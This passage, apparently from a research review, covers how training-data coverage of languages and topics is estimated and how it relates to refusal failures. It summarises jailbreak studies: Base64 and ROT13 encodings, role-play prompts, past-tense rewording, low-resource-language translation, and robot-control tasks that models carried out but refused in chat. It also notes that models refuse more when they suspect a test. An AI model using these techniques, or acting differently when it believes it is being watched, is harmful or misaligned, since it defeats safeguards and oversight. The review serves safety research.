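Two checks used public datasets. In the first, ranges fitted on one dataset contained at least 96% of the polluted tokens' true frequencies in another, but only 60% to 69% when that other dataset was Dolma, OLMo's training set. In the second, the estimated share of polluted text in the Chinese part of mC4, a web dataset, was 3.13%, while the true share was 2.14%. That estimate is about 50% too high, but still accurate enough to tell a badly polluted dataset from a clean one.

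Their most striking claim about GPT-4o is weaker. They estimate that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress, whose name is a GPT-4o token, made up about 0.5% of the data. When they added such pages to a public dataset at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, 185,946. But they describe the 0.5% in one place as a share of all the training data and in another as a share of the Chinese part. Hayase and colleagues estimate that Chinese made up only 0.8% of the tokenizer's sample. If both estimates are right, 0.5% of all the data would equal more than half of all the Chinese text, while 0.5% of the Chinese part would be 0.004% of the whole sample.

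It is also doubtful that the model saw this much spam. GPT-4o correctly repeated 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from the later stages. OpenAI may instead have removed much of the spam after building the tokenizer. In that case, the model could have hardly ever seen some phrases with high estimated frequencies.

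### Shares of the public web

Common Crawl is the easiest proxy to use because it requires no access to the model. Researchers often sort languages into tiers by their share of it: high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Using the same tiers for every model is convenient, but it is also the main problem, because developers don't train on unmodified web data.

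*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the makeup of several models' training data from text the models generated, and compares these estimates with a sample of Common Crawl.

| | English | Russian | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
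| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

If these estimates are roughly right, Russian, German and Spanish are high-resource languages on the web but medium-resource ones for Llama 3.1. The estimates also support Truong and colleagues' grouping of languages for Qwen3.

Some of the differences come from deliberate rebalancing. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes temperature-based sampling, a common way to give small languages more weight. If a language's original share is p, the developer samples it in proportion to p^(1/T), where T is above 1. Google used a T of 3.33 for mT5, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another got only about eight times as much weight. The languages still rank in the same order by weight, but a small language's extra weight may come from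 repeating the same few documents, which teaches a model less than new ones would.

Less deliberate choices change the order of languages by share. *TokEval* (2026) documents a training mix drawn from FineWeb2, a cleaned web dataset. Among its 30 languages other than English, Russian rose from 32.9% of the text to 54.2%, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%. The developers sampled whole documents by set weights, so languages with longer documents gained share. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a further shift from the tokenizer alone. Chinese's share of what the model trained on was up to 38% higher than its share of the text drawn for training, and Tamil's was up to 41% lower.

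Web shares are an even poorer guide to dangerous subjects, since developers may remove those on purpose. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss* model card that it filtered harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, so the model should have seen much less of this material than the web contains. A crawl also leaves out synthetic text, which developers generate with other models and add to the training data.

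### Inferring the mixture from what a model writes

A model learns to imitate its training text, so the text it generates without a prompt should have a similar mix of languages and topics. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) was an early proposal to estimate training proportions from such generated text. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, given only the start-of-text marker, and identified the language of each text.

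They could check the results against Llama 2, because Meta published its language shares. The rank correlation was 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, so roughly nine in ten pairs of languages came out in the right order. For the versions Meta had trained further to follow instructions, the correlation fell to about 0.6, or eight pairs in ten. This is a serious limitation, because companies usually offer only the further-trained version of a closed model.

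Rare languages are also hard to measure by sampling. A language that makes up 0.01% of the output should appear in about ten of the 100,000 texts. One that makes up 0.001% should appear in about one, and more than a third of the time it won't appear at all. A tester could generate more texts, but programs for identifying languages sometimes mislabel them, and the texts mislabeled as a very rare language can easily outnumber the genuine ones.

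The same approach works for subjects and types of text. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sorted 5,000 to 10,000 freely generated texts from each model into categories such as web pages, books and code. For web pages, the estimated share correlated at 0.916 with the share that developers had documented.

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the sorting program's typical mistakes. Suppose a model's output consists only of books and web pages, and the program labels 34% of it as books. The program recognises 90% of book passages but also mislabels 20% of web pages as books. If b is the true share of books, then 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.34, so b is 20%. The paper solves the same kind of equation for all the categories at once.

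Accuracy here is the overlap between the estimated mixture and the true one. The overlap was 79% to 95% for six broad categories, 62% to 66% for 17 narrower ones, and 30% for 87 programming languages. It was 86% for OLMo 3, which was held out as a final test.

Despite the 86% overlap, the estimate was far off for Wikipedia, the smallest of the six categories. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of OLMo 3's training data, but the estimate was 8.31%, about 200 times too high. Books made up 12.6%, and the estimate was 3.4%. The overlap is still high because web pages dominate the mixture and their estimate was nearly right. A tester using these estimates to find thin coverage would have missed Wikipedia.

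The results also depend on how the tester prompts the model. The overlap for a small OLMo model was 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts that asked for explanatory writing. Luo and colleagues note that post-training can distort the output, and they haven't tested the method on multilingual data.

### Tokens per word and the model's own loss

A tokenizer usually cuts a language into longer pieces if the text it was trained on contained a lot of that language. The number of tokens per word is therefore a rough sign of coverage, and measuring it takes only the tokenizer and some sample text. However, languages differ in how much meaning they put into a word. Finnish often uses one long word where English uses several, so Finnish would need more tokens per word even with equal coverage. A small language can also look well covered because it resembles a large one, as Afrikaans resembles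 Dutch.

Hayase and colleagues tested an improved version of this measure. They used bytes per token instead of tokens per word, and compared each language's result with that of a tokenizer trained only on that language. Even so, languages with the same score could differ tenfold in their true share of the data. With 112 languages, the typical error was 0.84 percentage points, not much better than the 1.2 points for random guesses.

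Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and it is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. Loss comes from the model itself, so an old or borrowed tokenizer matters less, but the tester needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Tokens differ in length between languages, so testers should compare loss per byte or on translations of the same text.

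Loss depends on the kind of text as well as on coverage. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than good poetry, regardless of how much of each the model has read. Luo and colleagues tried to reconstruct training mixtures by counting how many sample texts of each type had a loss low enough to suggest that the model had trained on them. Their reconstructions overlapped with the true mixtures by 26% to 54%.

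Using loss to estimate coverage is also circular. Loss measures how well the model predicts a language, which is itself a kind of ability. If a researcher treats high loss as a sign of thin coverage, Premise 2 (that models perform worse where coverage was thin) becomes almost true by definition. Loss may still help find weak areas, but it is poor evidence that missing data caused them.

### Membership inference

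Membership inference methods estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a simple test that uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It assumes that an unseen text is likely to contain a few very improbable words, and that a text from the training data is less likely to. The test requires access to the model's probabilities.

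When texts from a model's training data (members) and texts outside it (non-members) come from the same source, many of the tests that use less compute do little better than chance at telling them apart. Early results looked promising partly because researchers often used articles from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer articles as non-members. The newer articles mention new events and names, so a test could succeed by detecting a text's date.

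Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether a test that needs much more computation would work. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on different random subsets of a web dataset. They could then compare the target model's loss on any text with the losses of models that had and hadn't been trained on it.

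The test's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Under realistic training conditions, the score never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. This fits the explanation in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) that a large model is trained on each text only a few times within an enormous dataset, so a single text changes its behaviour very little.

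A test that only weakly distinguishes texts in the training data from other texts is almost useless for estimating coverage. Suppose a test flags 60% of the texts that were in the data and 40% of those that weren't, and a tester applies it to 1,000 pages of Hausa. If the model saw a tenth of the pages, the test should flag about 420 of them. If it saw a fifth, the test should flag about 440. Chance alone moves the count by around 16, and the tester can't know the exact error rates for Hausa without Hausa pages that were definitely in the data.

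### Learning that crosses languages

Even an exact figure for a language's share of the training data wouldn't account for what the model learned from other languages. Takase and Honda compared models with different amounts of Japanese training. Scores on Japanese versions of general tests, such as school mathematics, rose with the total amount of training in all languages, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training in Japanese. For example, a further 210 billion tokens of mostly Japanese-focused training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's mathematics score in Japanese from 53% to 60% and its score on a set of questions about Japan from 31% to 58%.

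A model can score higher in mathematics in a language with less web text. Gemma 3 solved 84.4% of the problems in Swahili and 75.6% in Japanese, although Japanese makes up 4.2% of Common Crawl and Swahili less than 0.1%. Differences in translation quality may explain some of this. But a tester would be wrong to assume that Gemma is too weak in Swahili to answer a harmful request, and we can't tell from the web share whether its refusals carry over to Swahili as well as its arithmetic does.

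## Why refusals can fail where ability survives

Refusals may carry over to Swahili less well than arithmetic does, because a model learns to refuse from far fewer and less varied examples. This would be mismatched generalization, where the model understands a harmful request but answers it like any other. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, often rely on this, but refusals can also fail for reasons unrelated to gaps in the training data.

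### Telling mismatched generalization from other failures

The clearest example from Wei and colleagues uses Base64, a standard code that represents text as letters and digits. Large models learn to read it from the web during pretraining, but safety training examples are unlikely to be written in it. Wei and colleagues gave three models from 2023 the same 32 harmful requests in plain English and in Base64, and sorted the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered one plain request and 11 encoded ones, and Claude v1.3 answered no plain requests and 12 encoded ones.

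GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the 32 encoded requests and refused only two. Its other 29 responses were unclear because it couldn't read the code. Its low refusal rate makes it look much less safe than GPT-4, which refused 21 of the requests, but it gave far less help than GPT-4 did.

Refusals can also fail because a model's training objectives compete. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and some prompts include an instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses. These prompts can be in ordinary English, so thin coverage doesn't explain why they work. With one popular role-play prompt of this kind, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97% of the harmful requests and GPT-4 answered 75%. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, answered none.

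It can be hard to tell which failure caused a result. The test in which GPT-4 answered 11 encoded requests also changed the form of the reply. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered three of the 32, so the unfamiliar input accounts for only part of the effect. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the companies' safety data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

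In "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?", Wei et al. argue that making models larger won't close the gap between what they can do and what their safety training covers, because each new ability is one more thing safety training has to cover. GPT-4 mostly couldn't follow requests in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with another, but they expected a later model might. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

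### Ability multiplied by the chance of no refusal

A simple formula shows how ability and refusal combine:

harm = a × (1 − r)

Here, *a* is the chance that the model can give a useful answer, and *r* is the chance that it refuses. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Training coverage | Ability (a) | Refusal (r) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
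| Thin | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The risk is highest at middling coverage, so the language with the least data isn't necessarily the least safe. From thick to middling coverage, ability falls by about a quarter, but the chance of no refusal rises twentyfold, from 2% to 40%. From middling to thin coverage, that chance only doubles, while ability falls to a seventh of what it was. The chance of no refusal can't go above 100%, so it can't offset a continued fall in ability towards zero.

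Premise 3 requires refusals to weaken by more than ability does, which is stricter than necessary in this model. If a and r are always equal, harm is a × (1 − a), which rises from about 0.05 when both are 0.95 to 0.25 when both are 0.5. When refusals start out almost perfect, even a modest decline greatly increases the number of harmful requests that get through.

However, *a* has to be the model's ability on the requests it fails to refuse. If it fails to refuse only the requests it can't read, its ability on them is zero, and so is the harm. The real relationship could lie anywhere between these cases.

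*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores jailbreaks on both whether a model is willing to answer and how good the answer is. To isolate the effect on ability, the researchers tried jailbreak prompts on a model that doesn't refuse, and on harmless questions put to a safety-trained model. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made safety-trained models more willing to answer tended to make the answers worse. Unusual encodings often seemed to have this effect. A test that measures only whether the model refused will therefore exaggerate the danger of unfamiliar inputs.

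### Small models in seven languages

If the formula is roughly right, models with very little ability in a language should give few harmful answers in it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, small enough for phones and laptops. They put 70 harmful questions to each model in English and in translations into six other languages. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the average shares of questions that received a harmful answer:

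| | English | Italian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 models | 39% | 26% | 24% | 18% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| 17 models that support eight or more languages | 20% | 21% | 19% | 21% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| 42 models that support only English, or English and Chinese | 47% | 28% | 26% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

A prediction that less data means less safety would have ranked these languages almost backwards. Wang and colleagues group Italian and Chinese as high-resource, Korean and Arabic as medium-resource, and Bengali and Swahili as low-resource. They attribute the low rates in Swahili to the models' inability to write coherently in it, and warn against treating those rates as a sign of safety. Poor translation could also lower the rates. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human translators raised success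 rates by about 30% in isiXhosa and isiZulu compared with machine translation.

The results fit the part of the formula that covers low ability, but they are much weaker evidence for a peak at medium coverage. Wang and colleagues say that mismatched generalization makes multilingual models relatively vulnerable in medium-resource languages. On average, though, the 17 multilingual models gave harmful answers only slightly more often in Korean than in English, and less often in Arabic. The 42 other models gave harmful answers most often in English, the language they know best. Many of them have weak safety training even in English, so the invented numbers in the table's first row, which combine thick coverage with a 98% refusal rate, don't describe them.

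Lack of ability also protected some of these models in English. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of the questions when asked directly, but to only about 1% when a jailbreak method led up to the request over several messages. Wang and colleagues measured how relevant the replies were and found that models like this one lost track of what the user wanted. Across the 59 models, those with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to give fewer harmful answers to direct requests (a rank correlation of −0.71) but more to one of the elaborate jailbreaks (+0.55). Even the answers counted as harmful were often poor, since many of the weaker models repeated the same phrases.

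Models differ in which languages have middling coverage in the sense used here. Gemma 3 1B gave no harmful answers in Swahili. Takase and Honda's Gemma 3 model, presumably a larger one, was good at mathematics in Swahili, so Swahili could be close to the peak of risk for that model. A ranking of languages by risk may not transfer from a small model to a large one, even if both learned from the same text.

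### Safety-training coverage leaves no comparable trace

This is a serious problem for Premise 4. Embeddings and tokenizers give evidence about pretraining coverage, but the danger depends on the gap between pretraining coverage and safety-training coverage. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so its merges can't reflect later safety examples. Those examples also consist mostly of ordinary words the model already learned in pretraining. A token's embedding may show that a word was common in the training data, but not whether the model learned to refuse requests containing it.

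Suppose a model has an ability of 0.70 in two languages with equal amounts of pretraining text, but refuses 95% of harmful requests in one and 60% in the other. Multiplying ability by the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse gives a harm of 0.035 in the first language and 0.28 in the second. Harm is eight times higher in the second language, even though the two could look identical in every measurement of pretraining coverage.

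Those measurements could still help if safety data is usually scarce where web text is scarce. But safety data can also have gaps where pretraining text is most plentiful.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

In 2024, changing the tense of a harmful request was often enough to stop a model from refusing it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the request as answered if GPT-4 judged any of the replies harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

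| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Allowing 20 attempts per request raises the rates, but GPT-4o gave a harmful reply to 57% of the requests on the first attempt. The rates also depend on the judge, with GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts falling from 88% to 65% when Llama 3 70B was the judge. None of these models is current, so the figures are useful as history and as a test of the theory, but not as a guide to today's models.

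Past-tense English is among the most common kinds of text in pretraining data, so no measure of gaps in that data would have identified it as a weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety examples may have contained too few harmful requests about the past. To test a remedy, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mix of ordinary conversations and past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50.

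When refusals made up 2% of the added training data, the success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. So a small amount of the missing kind of example closed a gap that the enormous pretraining data had left open. But the model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 3% of a set of harmless requests on similar topics before the extra training, 6% after training with 2% refusals, and 22% after training with 5%.

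Another possible explanation, besides missing examples, is that a model may have learned to treat questions about how people once did something as innocent, because they usually are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also raise this possibility, which would help explain why the future tense worked less well. The extra training could have overridden this tendency rather than filled a gap, which would fit the rise in wrong refusals.

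### Models that refuse in chat and comply as robots

Current models can show a similar gap when they act instead of writing instructions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, October 2026) introduced RoboHarm, a set of five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot. One task is to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a doll. The other four sound ordinary but are dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in a pot of water.

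They gave these tasks to seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and changed only how each model received the task and responded. In text, the models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions, and 84% when told they controlled a robot and had to give a plan. In simulation, refusals fell to 25% when the models wrote a program for the robot, and to 19% when they saw camera images and moved the grippers themselves. Six of the models then controlled the grippers of a real robot in 612 trials and refused 18% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every task in text but none on the real robot.

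When the models planned in text with a list of the objects, they refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, the toaster and the power bank. With the same list and control of the grippers in simulation, they refused none, so a lack of information about the objects doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

Sun and colleagues regard this as a failure of safety training to generalize to inputs the model can still handle. The transcripts from the real robot suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The most common problem was misidentifying an object. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll, and the two Sol models called it things like "a bag of pink food". In other trials, the model named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In the 174 trials where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models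 bring up these dangers in text.

A model has to understand a harmful question in Bengali to answer it, so a model too weak to recognise the harm is probably too weak to help. A robot, however, can move a can to a burner without its model recognising what will happen to the can. The lack of understanding makes refusal less likely but leaves the ability to do harm almost intact, and the formula handles this case badly if it uses a single number for ability.

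The drop also varied by task. Both Claude models complied with every user's text request involving the doll, yet the doll task drew more refusals than any other on the real robot. Each task had only one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues also note that models that suspect a test tend to refuse more, so refusals may be rarer in ordinary use.

### Training a model to reason from a written policy

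The main counter-evidence comes from a method that teaches a model the rules as well as examples of following them. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which OpenAI used to train its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds the relevant safety policy to a set of prompts and has a model reason about the policy and answer. It removes the policy text, filters out poor answers, and trains the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn what the policy contains. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good answers, as scored by a second model that can see the policy.

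This could close the gap, because the model can work out what an unfamiliar input means before it decides whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user writes to o1 in ROT13 and asks for help hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message into plain English, compares the request with the policy and refuses. GPT-4 mostly couldn't follow ROT13 in 2023, and Wei and colleagues had expected a new vulnerability once models learned to read it. In this example, that ability makes the refusal possible.

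OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to situations outside the safety training data. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from separate experiments. It finds that models with ordinary refusal training have the knowledge to recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks but use it inconsistently, because they have learned to rely on superficial features of a request. Training them to reason from guidelines made their refusals generalize much better.

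If this worked everywhere, refusals would be strong wherever the model had enough ability to be dangerous. The peak at middling coverage would flatten, and a tester could learn little about refusals from coverage. Later tests suggest it works only partly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried their past-tense requests on two early o-series models, o1-mini and o1-preview, whose training also included reasoning about OpenAI's policies. The requests succeeded 84% and 78% of the time, close to the rate for GPT-4o. Summaries of the models' reasoning often described a request as possibly harmful but treated it as a historical question. Many of the answers were less specific than those of other models, though, so they gave less help than the success rates suggest.

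In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later found a related weakness in o3, another model trained this way. They compared two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics, one neutral in tone and one that sounded more suspicious. The o3 model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other. It could understand both, since both were in clear English, but it had learned to judge intent from the wording, and the neutral wording suggested nothing harmful.

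Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones. In principle, the new method should also depend less on how familiar the request is, because dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whatever the tense or language of the question. The robot results are a reason not to expect too much from this, since GPT-5.6 Sol came after GPT-5 and presumably had similar training, yet never refused when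 it controlled the real robot.

The language of the reasoning used in safety training may also matter. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment in which safety training with English reasoning carried over to other languages less well than training with translated reasoning. The experiment used only one very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests that training data may need to include policy reasoning in other languages.

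Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) ran a larger test in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven reasoning models as teachers for six smaller models and examining the students' answers to jailbreaks. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. In a significant share of these failures, the student answered the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers also tended to be closer to what the student would have written before the safety training, as measured by token probabilities and internal activations.

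They used this pattern to choose among eight answers, picking the one whose activations differed most from those of the original model. On three sets of jailbreaks, this reduced the success rate by 28% to 35% on average, relative to taking a single answer. Safety training therefore leaves a measurable trace, but a different kind from an embedding's norm. A tester needs both versions of the model and has to generate answers to harmful requests before comparing activations, so the method can't be used to choose in advance which requests to try.

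## Refusals in low-resource languages

Researchers have tested the link between training coverage and refusals more often for languages than for single tokens or topics. The first results, from 2023, suggested that models refuse less reliably in languages with less training text. That still holds for many downloadable models. The gap is usually smaller and less consistent in leading commercial models, and some of the reported gap comes from how researchers translated the requests or judged the replies.

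### The first tests, in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and sorted them by hand into answers, refusals and unclear replies. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it answered 79% of them in at least one of four low-resource languages.

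The 79% figure counts requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four attempts. In a single low-resource language, GPT-4 answered 35% of the requests on average, compared with 8% in a medium-resource language and 3% in a high-resource one. Among the four low-resource languages, the rate was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

The model refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, compared with 45% of those in Scots Gaelic. But two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. It often just named the language or translated the request into English, and it sometimes misread a word, such as taking a computer "script" for a theatre script. Hmong therefore had the lowest refusal rate of the four languages but only the third-highest rate of harmful answers, which fits with risk peaking at middling levels of training data coverage.

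In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first tested ChatGPT on 15 difficult requests in 30 languages. It gave unsafe replies to about 11% of requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. Native speakers then translated 315 requests into nine languages, and the researchers tested both ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of the requests in English, and on average to 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource ones and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 1.0% in English and 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2% in high-, medium- and low-resource languages.

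Bengali accounts for much of ChatGPT's low-resource average. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.3% of the Bengali requests, so its average for the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have been about 8.3%, which is lower than its average for the medium-resource languages. GPT-4's results do not depend on Bengali in the same way, since its average for Swahili and Javanese was still about 8.9%.

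The averages also depend on how each study groups languages. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues class it as medium-resource. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 and got almost the same rate, 12.7% and 13.3%. This result raised the low-resource average in the first study and the medium-resource average in the second.

When Deng and colleagues added a popular English jailbreak prompt, the differences between languages mostly disappeared. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses was 72% in English, 83% in Arabic and 83% in Bengali. They suspect that the jailbreak prompt influenced the model so strongly that the language of the request hardly mattered. If so, a language's coverage in the training data would predict a model's responses to ordinary users better than its responses to determined attackers.

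*All Languages Matter* (2023), published in the same month as both studies, also found more unsafe replies in every other language it tested than in English. It reports that safety training in English carries over somewhat to other languages, but not enough.

### More safety data or a better grasp of the language

These tests don't show whether the models lacked safety examples in the weak languages or had too little command of them to apply what they had learned in English. Researchers can investigate this by adding the missing examples. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages and then trained it on them. Its rate of unsafe responses fell by about 6 percentage points for plain requests and 21 points for requests with the jailbreak prompt, which suggests that a shortage of safety examples was part of the problem.

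*The Language Barrier* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a different result. The researchers translated a public dataset of human preferences between answers and used it to train a model in one or several languages. Training in high-resource languages made harmful replies less common, but training in low-resource languages had little or no effect.

Both results could be right if ChatGPT knew the languages well enough to learn from the new examples and the other model did not. In that case, a model with little pretraining data in a language would also learn little from safety examples in that language. Developers could not then make a model safe in its weakest languages just by translating the English safety examples.

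### Six models in ten languages

The prediction can be compared across several kinds of model using a later paper, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025). The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in ten languages. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, which covers subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons, then repeated the test with the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid. Native speakers checked samples of 100 replies in each language except Swahili, for which the team had not yet found an annotator.

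The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to plain HarmBench requests. It omits Spanish and German, whose rates were mostly similar to those in English and Chinese.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Turkish | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
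| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

Results from the four downloadable models support the prediction well. Suppose a tester had time for only three of the nine non-English languages, and chose the three that Atil and colleagues class as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). For Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B, those three languages have the highest unsafe rates. For each of the other two models, the tester would find two of the worst three languages and miss Turkish. Across the four models, the tester would find ten of the twelve worst cases, compared with an average of four if the languages were chosen at random.

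For Claude Sonnet 4, the same choice includes only one of the three worst languages, no better than chance. English and Swahili tie for the highest rate, and Bengali has the lowest. GPT-4o's rates range from 3% to 8%, a difference of ten replies out of the 200 requests per language, and its rate in Telugu is the same as in English. Coverage is almost no help to a tester in predicting how either model handles plain requests.

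The prediction is also weak within the low-resource group. Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly higher rate in Telugu than in Swahili on HarmBench, but on AdvBench the two are almost equal, at 34% and 35%, while Bengali is at 52%. Qwen2.5 7B's rate in Swahili rises from 17% on HarmBench to 36% on AdvBench, although AdvBench is the easier set for every model in English. The order of the three languages depends on the model and the requests, so a fixed ranking by amount of text can't always predict it.

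Atil and colleagues also compared each model's unsafe rate in each language with its accuracy on general tests in that language. The rank correlation was −0.70. A correlation of this size typically means that, for any two combinations of model and language, the one with lower accuracy has the higher unsafe rate about three times out of four. However, the calculation appears to pool all six models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are more capable than the small models and also give fewer unsafe replies in nearly every language, which would produce some correlation even if language made no difference within any model.

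Accuracy is also a measure of ability, not coverage, though a tester can measure it on a closed model. The correlation supports the idea that refusals and ability decline together. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Atil and colleagues excluded invalid replies from their results and did not score the quality of the unsafe ones.

### Jailbreak prompts change the order

Atil and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of jailbreak. One restated each request in formal logic, and the other surrounded it with text designed to discourage a refusal. They report that these attacks reversed the safety ranking of the languages, and that English went from safest to least safe under the logic jailbreak. They suggest that models understand unusual requests better in languages they know well.

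Averaging their HarmBench results by group shows that this is true for only some models. The "high" group is English, Spanish, German and Chinese, and the "low" group is Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The figures are percentages of unsafe replies.

| Model | Plain, high | Plain, low | Logic, high | Logic, low | Anti-refusal text, high | Anti-refusal text, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 6 | 56 | 60 | 21 | 53 |
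| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 36 | 70 | 27 | 95 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 30 | 54 | 39 | 97 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 50 | 65 | 38 | 93 | 71 |
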